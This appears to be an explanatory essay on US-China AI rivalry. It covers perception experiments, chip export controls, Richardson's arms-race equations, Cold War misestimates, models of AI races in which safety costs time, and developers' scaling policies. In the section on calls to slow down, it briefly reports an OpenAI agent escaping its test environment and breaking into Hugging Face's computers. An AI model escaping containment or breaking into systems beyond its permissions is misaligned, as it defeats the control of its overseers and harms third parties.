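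Nationality alone does not explain this. Abbe describes an experiment in which students in China's Zhejiang province could send money to a partner in a game. Taking the partner's perspective led them to send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both sides took the other's perspective reached peaceful outcomes more often, while pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for each other, did so less often.

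American opinion has also changed since 2016. In Pew Research Center polls that Abbe cites, the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. By 2026 opinion had softened somewhat, but 71 percent still viewed China unfavourably. Abbe suggests that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese participants did, which is plausible, but only a new experiment could show it.

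*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports parallel experiments run in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. Respondents were prompted to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side threatens the other. None of these prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat. However, a short survey prompt is a weak substitute for years of trade or diplomacy, so the results are better evidence that reassuring words fail than that reassuring policies would.

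*The Damocles Delusion* finds that a sense of power can increase the threat people perceive. In its American experiment, people perceived more threat when power was rising than when it was declining. In US foreign policy documents from the Cold War, a greater sense of American power likewise went with greater perceived threats from the Soviet Union and China. If this holds for AI, an American lead could make Washington more alarmed about Chinese progress.

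Ordinary people, who do not set export policy, answered most of these surveys. Kertzer compared elites with the public across 162 paired experimental treatments in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between them. This makes the surveys more relevant to governments, though officials also have intelligence reports and time to question a first impression. The perspective-taking studies mostly measure what respondents want to do after considering a rival's view, and do not establish whether they understood it. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, identifies the link between trying to take a rival's view and understanding it accurately as a gap in the research.

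### Chip controls seen from two capitals

In the autumn of 2022, when the United States imposed its chip controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the controls, says the official case relied on military-civil fusion and on the risk that China would use the chips in supercomputers that model weapons. The essay argues that the controls were meant to slow Chinese AI in general. It also claims that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

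Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that the American-led system of AI rules and alliances is widely seen in China as exclusive. In this view, its security language conceals "a strategic intent to contain China's development".

The US government's decision in April 2025 to ban exports of Nvidia's H20 chip seemed to support this interpretation. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier controls. A Chinese official could reason that a government worried only about weapons would probably not have banned it. According to the Cairo Review, US officials saw the chip as the last hardware chokepoint, because China needed it to run advanced AI systems after training them.

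On that account, Beijing was right that the immediate aim of the H20 ban was to slow Chinese AI as a whole. The ban is strong evidence of that aim but much weaker evidence of the motive behind it. A government that feared Chinese weapons might ban the H20 because the same chips can serve civilian and military systems, but a government that wanted to keep China economically weak would ban it too.

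### Chinese proposals seen from Washington

China has proposed international AI rules and called for rules on military AI under the United Nations. In September 2026 it released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint, China warns in the document of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether AI could exceed human control. The American columnist takes the framework's publication in English as a sign that China was addressing Western audiences.

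That inference is reasonable, but it reveals little about China's sincerity. A government would want foreigners to read its warning whether it feared losing control of AI or wanted to look responsible while its companies caught up. China's domestic rules are better evidence because they impose costs on Chinese companies. The columnist calls those rules burdensome and argues that American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for inaction.

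Xiao writes that Americans increasingly view Chinese AI in terms of rivalry, and that any proposal for cooperation is first judged by which side it would benefit. She also writes that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often regard trust as a condition for cooperation. If American officials propose inspections as a first step and China refuses, the Americans may conclude that China has something to hide. But Chinese officials may have refused because they think inspections between distrustful rivals carry more risk than benefit. American officials can't tell from the refusal alone which explanation is right.

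### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This and other incidents led more people in the American industry to call for slower development. According to the columnist in Mint, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back.

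That suspicion makes sense if developers everywhere would slow down equally, because the Americans would then keep their lead. If only the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up. Beijing also has some evidence for its view. The Cairo Review reports that in March 2025 Anthropic, an American developer that warns about the dangers of AI, urged the US government to keep strict controls on chip exports to China. An observer could easily conclude that the company's warnings served the same purpose as its lobbying.

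But Anthropic has also warned investors about existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering. It would have little reason to alarm them if it had invented the dangers to restrain Chinese rivals, although companies often list remote risks to protect themselves legally. Those calling for a slowdown would give stronger evidence of their sincerity by slowing down themselves, since a signal that requires a sacrifice is harder to fake.

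Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether attitudes differed because Chinese AI was not advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried American companies. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

An American who already expects China to exploit any pause could take Xu's remark as an admission, but it could equally be an honest observation that developers worry less about failures they have not yet seen. Xu leads a company that wants Chinese AI to grow, and he was not necessarily announcing government policy. Other Chinese developers have expressed concern. A recent paper from DeepSeek, co-written by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

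### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. The description can persuade governments that they must hurry, and it makes cooperation look like a way to lose.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao describes how this might happen between the United States and China. If officials believe one side's gain is the other's loss, they will interpret even the other side's precautions as attempts to get ahead. They then share less information and put speed first, which the other side sees as proof that it is in a race. In Bayesian terms, talk of a race lowers the probability officials assign to a harmless explanation, as when the colleague in country B replaced 0.8 with 0.3.

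Some experimental evidence suggests that descriptions of a rival affect behaviour. *War or Peace* reports two studies that used a game in which players could strike first. In one, 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played against each other. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, and players who saw more competition between the countries attacked more. In the other, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews that presented economic ties with China either positively or negatively. The positive interviews reduced first strikes against Chinese players, while the negative ones made viewers angrier about China's rise and increased strikes. The attacks were mainly defensive.

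This result appears to conflict with Bell and Quek's finding that prompts about economic ties did little to reduce perceived threat. The two studies measured different things, and a televised interview may have more influence than a survey prompt. The groups in *War or Peace* were also small. Neither study used the word "race", so the support for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is indirect.

The effect of the language is even harder to isolate in real policy. The Trump administration spoke of "winning the AI race" while the United States was restricting chip sales and paying for new infrastructure. Chinese officials would have had reason to worry about the chip restrictions however the Americans described them. Race language probably makes rivals more likely to see such actions as hostile, but nobody has shown that it started the competition.

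Recent work on China's aims raises the possibility that China and the United States are pursuing different goals in AI. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In his account, the United States concentrates on breakthroughs in the most capable models, while China puts more effort into spreading AI through industry and public administration.

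The absence of the term "AGI" is not strong evidence that China lacks the ambition to build it. Lu himself writes of a Chinese "pathway toward AGI". The Mint column cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms. An American could therefore underestimate the work by searching Chinese documents for "AGI", or overestimate it by assuming that every large Chinese AI project aims at AGI.

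### Some suspicions are accurate

Qi Haotian, who writes on military AI in the same collection, argues that China and the United States both hope to use new technology to change the balance in their favour, so their competition is not simply a security dilemma. If he is right, an American who believes that China wants a military advantage from AI has not misread China's aims, and neither has a Chinese official who believes the same of the United States.

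Such a belief can be correct and still leave open the most important question, which is whether the rival is greedy or insecure. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but that the security dilemma makes the choice harder when the state is insecure. The Bayesian example, with only "aggressive" and "commercial" as options, is too simple to capture this distinction, because an insecure state also builds computing clusters.

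Suppose the analyst in country B thinks A is equally likely to be greedy, insecure or commercial. A greedy or an insecure country would build a cluster with probability 0.9, and a commercial one with probability 0.8. After three independent sightings, the analyst should lower the chance that A is commercial from 33 to 26 percent and raise the chances that it is greedy or insecure to 37 percent each. However many clusters A builds, the odds between greedy and insecure will stay even, because both kinds of country are equally likely to build them.

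## How one side's build-up feeds the other's

The analyst in country B cannot tell from A's computing clusters whether A is greedy or insecure, but B's government still has to decide how much to build in response. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, described such decisions with two equations. He assumed that governments react almost mechanically, and said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". No real government behaves quite like that, but the equations let us work out how one side's wrong estimate affects the build-up on both sides.

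### Richardson's two equations

Let *x* be country A's level of arms and *y* country B's. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The term *ky* makes A build faster the more arms B has, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts. The term *ax* is restraint. Arms cost money and exhaust the public's patience, so the more A already has, the more slowly it adds to them. The last term, *g*, is a standing grievance, which makes A build even if B has no arms. It is negative if A is content with things as they are. B's equation works the same way.

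Both levels settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that restraint on the two sides outweighs reaction. If *kl* is greater, a small push sends the levels further and further from balance. The loop gain is *kl* divided by *ab*, so the system is stable when the loop gain is below 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side has a reaction of 0.8, a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 1. The levels stop changing when 0.8*x* − *x* + 1 = 0, so each side settles at 5. But each side can react only to its estimate of the other's arms. If both overestimate by 20 percent, each behaves as if its reaction were 0.96, and they settle at 25. If both overestimate by 25 percent, the reaction becomes 1 and cancels restraint, so the levels never settle and grievance keeps adding 1 unit a year to each side's arms.

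The table assumes that both sides start with no arms and that one unit of time is a year.

| Error in each side's estimate | Effective reaction | Loop gain | Level after ten years | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent too low | 0.64 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 20 percent too high | 0.96 | 0.92 | 8.2 | 25 |
| 25 percent too high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | None |

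Overestimating by 20 percent raises the level at which the build-up settles by 20 units, while underestimating by 20 percent lowers it by only about 2. It is also hard to tell early on whether a build-up will stop. After ten years, the build-up that will settle at 25 has reached 8.2, and the one that will never settle has reached 10.

A mistake on one side is enough to raise both sides' arms levels. If A overestimates by 20 percent and B's estimates are perfect, A settles at about 8.4 and B at about 7.8. B ends up with 55 percent more arms than if A's estimates had also been perfect.

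Under these equations, two contented countries can also race. Suppose that reaction (*k*) is 1.25, restraint is 1 and grievance (*g*) is −1 on both sides. Both will disarm if each starts with 3 units of arms, but if each starts with 5, both will build without limit, although neither has any quarrel with the other. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, cases like this led Richardson to think that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent (a large *g*) is really defensiveness (a large *k*).

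Richardson considered a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the two arms levels instead of the rival's total. If both sides see the gap correctly, their arms levels always settle, and he thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur. But if the reaction to the gap is 4 and restraint is 1, a race without limit becomes possible once both sides overestimate the other's arms by 25 percent, because each then sees itself as behind even when they are level.

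A country's estimate of its rival can be out of date as well as wrong. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay to each side's reaction. As the delay passes certain critical values, the two sides' arms levels can begin to cycle instead of settling. In the resulting "chronic arms race", countries build up until the economic burden tires them, relax, and then become alarmed again. A government that learns of a rival's unreleased AI model months after the rival begins to use it would be reacting with this kind of delay. It is not known whether the delays in AI are long enough to produce cycles.

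Instability in Richardson's sense concerns quantities. He thought exponential growth could lead to war, but Smith points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

### A good fit from four points

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The annual increases were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. These increases lie close to a straight line when plotted against the combined budget, as the equations predict. The slope implies that reaction exceeded restraint by about 0.73 a year, which would make the system unstable.

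Four data points are a weak test, and adding the budgets together hides who was reacting to whom. Between 1909 and 1911 France's budget grew by 17 percent while Germany's fell slightly. Germany's then jumped by 40 percent between 1912 and 1913, which may have been a late reaction to France and Russia or may have had domestic causes. Smith calls this an identification problem. The same curve can appear when two countries react to each other, when both react to a third, or when each country's arms industry and general staff push up spending at home.

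Later studies have also given the equations little support. Smith concludes that data on military spending provide only limited evidence for stable reactions of Richardson's type. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both countries acquired nuclear weapons. The results also depend heavily on choices such as the exchange rate and the measure of spending, and a researcher who tries enough combinations can usually find one that confirms the theory. Some governments do announce a reaction rule, however. Before 1914, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which is close to stating a value for *k*.

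### The missile gap

Khrushchev declared in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By the time the Americans learned in 1961 that such estimates were wrong, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These figures come from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). According to the paper, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would give in to their demands if it believed it was far behind, but the Americans built missiles instead.

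The false estimate clearly helped to start the American build-up, but it is less clear that the estimate explains how large the build-up became. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965 and, on these figures, acquired over 95 percent of them after learning that the gap was in its own favour. If American leaders had been following Richardson's equation, the correction should have slowed them down sharply.

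Domestic politics may account for some of the difference. David Halberstam's history *The Best and the Brightest* reports that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought about 1,000 missiles was the lowest number he could defend in Congress. Air Force commanders wanted far more. Once Washington had ordered the missiles and Congress had paid for them, cancelling them would have required a separate decision, and a better estimate of Soviet forces did not lead to one. Soviet leaders could not infer these reasons from the number of silos. They saw a rival with a large and growing lead and built up their own forces through the later 1960s.

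### Tallinn and multiple warheads

In the mid-1960s American intelligence found a new line of missile sites in the north-western Soviet Union, near the Estonian capital, Tallinn. Some analysts, especially in the Air Force, thought the missiles might shoot down incoming warheads. Most CIA analysts came to believe, correctly, that they were meant for high-flying aircraft.

One way to overcome a possible Soviet missile defence was to put several warheads on each missile and aim them at different targets. The United States began flight tests of such missiles in 1968 and started deploying them in 1970. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed research at the Pentagon, later described this as an American reaction to a defence that did not exist.

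The United States also had other reasons to build multiple warheads. The Soviet Union was building a real missile defence around Moscow, so the fear had some basis. Multiple warheads also let the Air Force and Navy cover more targets without buying more missiles, and engineers had already learned how to release several satellites from one rocket. Ted Greenwood's history *Making the MIRV* (1975) attributes the decision to a combination of these pressures. Deployment went ahead even after most analysts had stopped believing that the Tallinn missiles could intercept warheads. The misreading gave supporters a strong argument at a useful moment, but the United States might well have built the weapons without it.

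### Forecasts that ran too low

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, challenged the idea, which both stories might suggest, that governments habitually exaggerate. In a 1974 *Foreign Policy* article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts were often too low, and in many cases even the top of the range fell short. He also argued that US spending on strategic forces had declined, which is hard to reconcile with a race driven by exaggerated fear.

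Wohlstetter's finding is consistent with the missile gap, which came earlier, and with Tallinn, because he counted missiles and bombers, not defences. It does show that rivals do not always overestimate each other. American analysts in the 1960s may have overcorrected after their embarrassment over the missile gap. In the illustrative model, underestimates on both sides lower the resting level. But real governments eventually discover such errors, and a government that has to revise its estimates upwards several years in a row may conclude that its rival has suddenly sped up.

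### Causes inside each country

Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who considered it "highly dubious, if not completely false" and attributed build-ups to each country's own armaments policy. Smith also reports Nils Petter Gleditsch's long list of alternative explanations, which includes interest groups, authoritarian rule, obligations to allies and technological imperatives. In one technological explanation, designers build the next weapon because they have learned how to, and then look for a threat that justifies it.

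The distinction matters for the data centre in the valley. If B built its military computing centre because it feared A's, reassurance from A might stop the next one. If B's army had wanted the centre for years and used A's to justify the budget, reassurance would achieve little. In both cases B builds after A does, so to tell them apart an analyst would need to know what B had planned before A's project became visible, or find a case where A cut back and see whether B did too.

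New technology may also break an assumption in Richardson's equations. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, as summarised by Smith, point out that the model assumes constant or diminishing returns, so each extra unit of arms is worth no more than the last. If returns increase, the leader's advantage compounds, and weaker rivals have reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism. AI that speeds up the development of better AI would have increasing returns.

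### Is AI an arms race?

Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for AI competition. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he tests the term against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that definition, two or more countries with comparable capabilities and interdependent foreign policies increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Military spending normally grows about 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25 percent.

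Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but says they do not meet the one on spending. An estimate for 2020 put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most investment in it is private and does not go into weapons.

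The US defence request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI, much of it for drones. That is more than twice the 2020 figure, although the two figures cover different things, and little more than 1 percent of a request of about $1 trillion. In January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. An increase of that size would far exceed Wallace's threshold, but AI would account for only part of it. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. Outsiders doubt that this budget covers all of its military spending, but on the published figures the two countries do not both meet the definition.

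A rival may not separate private from military spending as Scharre does, which weakens this test. If Chinese officials believe that the Pentagon can use any large American data centre, they will count all of them as military. Kot's account of American export controls describes US officials reasoning in the same way about China. Defence budgets can then stay modest while each side reacts to the other's much larger total of private and military spending. So the military build-up in AI is not an arms race by Wallace's definition, but it can still involve the feedback that makes arms races worrying.

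Scharre agrees that the competition is dangerous but prefers to call it a security dilemma. Rivals can end up worse off without spending much. Germany was interested in chemical weapons during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both armies then suffered from a weapon that gave neither a significant advantage.

He expects AI to do similar harm if armed forces rush systems into service before testing them. Schedule pressure led the American V-22 aircraft programme to cut testing in this way. It carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme was not racing a foreign rival, so the case shows that deadlines can erode safety, but not how much competition adds to the problem.

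### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that choose how carefully to build, whereas the countries in Richardson's model choose only how much to build. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

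The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by 0.3 and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. Overtaking is then worth about 0.5 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the laggard will overtake. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.6. The laggard would then have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win, and winning that way is worth no more than the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader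 win.

In general, if the leader's safety is *s* and its lead is Δ, the laggard gains nothing by overtaking as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions. When one team is stronger, it still wins, but in these examples it has given up safety to keep the weaker one from trying to win.

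### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give zero risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is one in three when each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve, or about 42 percent, when both teams know both capabilities.

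When each team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if it is weak, because in this example its safety level is half its capability. A weak team wins only when the other team is weaker still, so the winner's safety falls below one half only 25 percent of the time. When the teams also know each other's capability, two strong teams that are close in capability will take as much risk as two weak ones. The winner's lead is then small enough to bring its safety below one half about 44 percent of the time.

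Openness can be safer than secrecy in this model. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is about 67 percent with full information and 78 percent when teams know only their own capability. The risk is still lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but a government could hardly choose that as a policy.

### When disclosure makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, a lead only makes winning more likely, and a parameter *m*, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much more likely. If two equally capable states race and one drops all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own, the careless state wins about 73 percent of the time when *m* is 1, and about 99.8 percent of the time when *m* is 6.

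In this model, when capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with strong enmity, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

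Luck explains the reversal, because if chance plays a large part in who wins, a state that drops its precautions improves its odds only slightly. Two states that know they are level can both see that this gain isn't worth the risk. When capabilities are secret, a state that knows it is weak still has reason to drop its precautions, because it fears that its rival is stronger. The exception is a bitter race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In that case, knowing that the rival is close gives each side the strongest reason to cut corners.

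Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases. In the missile gap, the United States rushed when the gap between the rivals was large and reliable information was scarce. Most states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not race. The launch of Sputnik revealed a close Soviet rival and set off the space race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and no rival raced to match them. These cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because the authors chose them as illustrations. The missile evidence also concerns how many missiles the United States built, and offers little insight into whether it neglected safety.

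The atomic bomb project is a better example of overestimating a rival. American scientists feared a German bomb, and in 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the team to wait for more calculations and tests. The team found that ignition was very unlikely and went ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about German progress.

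No one can measure *m* for AI. If progress comes mainly from spending more on computing power, a lead may translate reliably into victory, which would make *m* high, but *m* is low if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has yet had. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will believe a race is decisive when they expect rapid progress and are sure of the technical path. The case for disclosure would therefore weaken as developers grew more confident.

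### What else the race depends on

The expected length of the race also affects how carefully competitors behave. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this effect. If ignoring precautions lets a developer work 1.5 times as fast, developers in a short race would collectively do better with safe development whenever carelessness carries more than a 33 percent risk of a ruinous setback. But competition favours safe development only when that risk exceeds 78 percent. Between the two figures, developers neglect precautions even though they would all gain from taking them. In a long race, the final prize matters less than steady returns along the way, and safe developers can prevail at risks where careless ones would win a short race. Two companies that disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore disagree about how much care they can take and still compete.

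How bad rivals consider a disaster also affects whether they race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lowest value for both a disaster and a rival's victory is 0, which limits how much worse a disaster can be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, removes this limit. In its model, states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that considers catastrophe bad enough will pause out of self-interest. States are most likely to race when they are nearly level and feel certain that superintelligence is possible. In one intermediate case, the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

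Other models suggest that helping a laggard catch up can be dangerous. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that when safety becomes much more expensive as systems improve, a computing subsidy that brings two developers level encourages both to cut corners on safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer discourages this, because its competitors can no longer threaten it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that a weak laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Neither model includes the possibility that a government facing permanent inferiority might attack before its rival pulls away.

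*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a race in which companies promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise makes losing less painful and lowers effective enmity. If enmity is 1, the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies regard those donations as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity drops to about 0.56. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety then rises from 0.3 to 0.54.

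All these results depend on the assumption that precautions take time or money that a developer could otherwise use to win. That is plausible for lengthy testing before a release, but less so where customers refuse to buy unreliable products. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. A developer whose customers demand safety may gain by investing in it, in which case competition would encourage precautions.

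### What developers have done

Players in simulated AI races often behave as the race models predict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which participants play governments and AI companies. Players running companies tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. This finding is based on the recollections of three people who ran the games, and the players had no real money or lives at stake, so it is a reason to look for the same pattern in real companies but not evidence that it exists there.

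The strongest evidence about real companies comes from developers who say they changed their plans because of a rival. In late January 2025, as investors were reacting to DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", bringing them out sooner in response to a competitor.

Altman's post does not show which releases OpenAI moved up. OpenAI launched a reasoning model called o3-mini a few days later, but it had shown the model in December and had already said it would arrive at about that time. An observer who didn't know this could easily take o3-mini as one of the releases that moved. The post also does not show whether OpenAI shortened any safety tests, since a company can release a finished model earlier without testing it less.

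Google's response to ChatGPT is known mainly through journalists. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and the following month that an internal presentation proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing such technology. If the report is accurate, it documents the trade-off of safety for speed that the models assume. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine. Google's promotional material for Bard contained an error about a space telescope. Many observers reasonably blamed haste, but language models also made such errors without time pressure.

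Two written policies set out in advance how a developer may react to others. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to determine that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

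If two developers both followed this clause and saw each other accurately, they could not cause each other to weaken their safeguards, since neither would be the first to fall below the other. A decline would have to start with a third developer whose safeguards were weaker, or with a mistake. Suppose each thinks the other's safeguards are 20 percent weaker than they are, and sets its own 10 percent above that estimate. Each then adopts 88 percent of the other's true level. After five rounds, safeguards on both sides would have fallen by almost half, although each developer believed throughout that it was the more careful one. The promise to confirm the facts first is therefore the most important part of the clause.

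Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, makes a decision to pause depend on whether the company has a lead. The argument for such a condition is that a developer that pauses without a lead may only leave AI development to others who take less care. The condition resembles the rule in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. It also makes the commitment weakest in a close race, which is the most dangerous case in that model.

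Both documented policies permit a company to react to its rivals, but they aren't evidence that it has done so. An outsider would need a statement from the company or its internal records to show that a rival had caused OpenAI to weaken a safeguard, or Anthropic to continue when it would otherwise have paused. Developers also made pledges of restraint in 2026, so it would be wrong to assume that each will use every exception it has written for itself.

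A policy that depends on a lead also requires someone to measure the lead. Suppose a developer would pause if it were at least three months ahead. It is four months ahead, but it overestimates its closest rival's progress by two months, an error well within the spread of published estimates for Chinese and American models. It concludes it is only two months ahead and continues. The rival sees this, assumes the leader considers the race close, and has another reason to hurry.

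## When fear of a rival's lead becomes a reason to attack

A developer that overestimates its rival may hurry and neglect precautions. A government that makes the same mistake could also sabotage the rival's project or attack the rival itself. This can happen even when both sides would prefer peace. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, explained why in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

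### Reciprocal fear

Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can work this out, which gives him a reason to shoot before the burglar does, and the burglar can work that out too.

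Countries A and B can face the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the possible outcomes have these values for B, and that A's values are the same with the roles reversed:

| | A waits | A strikes |
|---|---|---|
| B waits | 10 | −10 |
| B strikes | 6 | −4 |

If B is sure that A will wait, B should wait too, because 10 is better than 6. If B is sure that A will strike, B should strike, because −4 is better than −10. This is a version of the Stag Hunt. B's choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to A striking. Waiting is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 10 − 20*q*. Striking is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 6 − 10*q*. Striking is better once *q* is above 40 percent.

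Suppose B puts the chance of an attack by A at only 10 percent, because a few reckless officials in A might get their way. On that estimate alone, B would wait. But neither side knows exactly how much the other would gain from a successful first strike. Suppose each knows only how this gain varies among governments in general, as shown in the next table. The third column gives the chance of attack above which each type of government would strike first. The last column gives the same threshold if better protection cuts the loss from an enemy's first strike from −10 to −6.

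| Governments in every 100 | Value of striking a rival that waits | Strikes if chance of attack exceeds | With better protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 10 | Strikes regardless | Strikes regardless |
| 15 | 9.4 | 9 percent | 23 percent |
| 20 | 8.5 | 20 percent | 43 percent |
| 55 | 6 | 40 percent | 67 percent |

The 10 reckless governments create a 10 percent chance of attack, which is enough to make the next 15 strike. That raises the chance to 25 percent, at which another 20 would strike, raising it to 45 percent. The remaining 55 have a threshold of 40 percent, so they strike as well. Ninety of the 100 governments would have preferred peace, but they decide to strike by reasoning alone, before any of them has done anything that a rival could observe.

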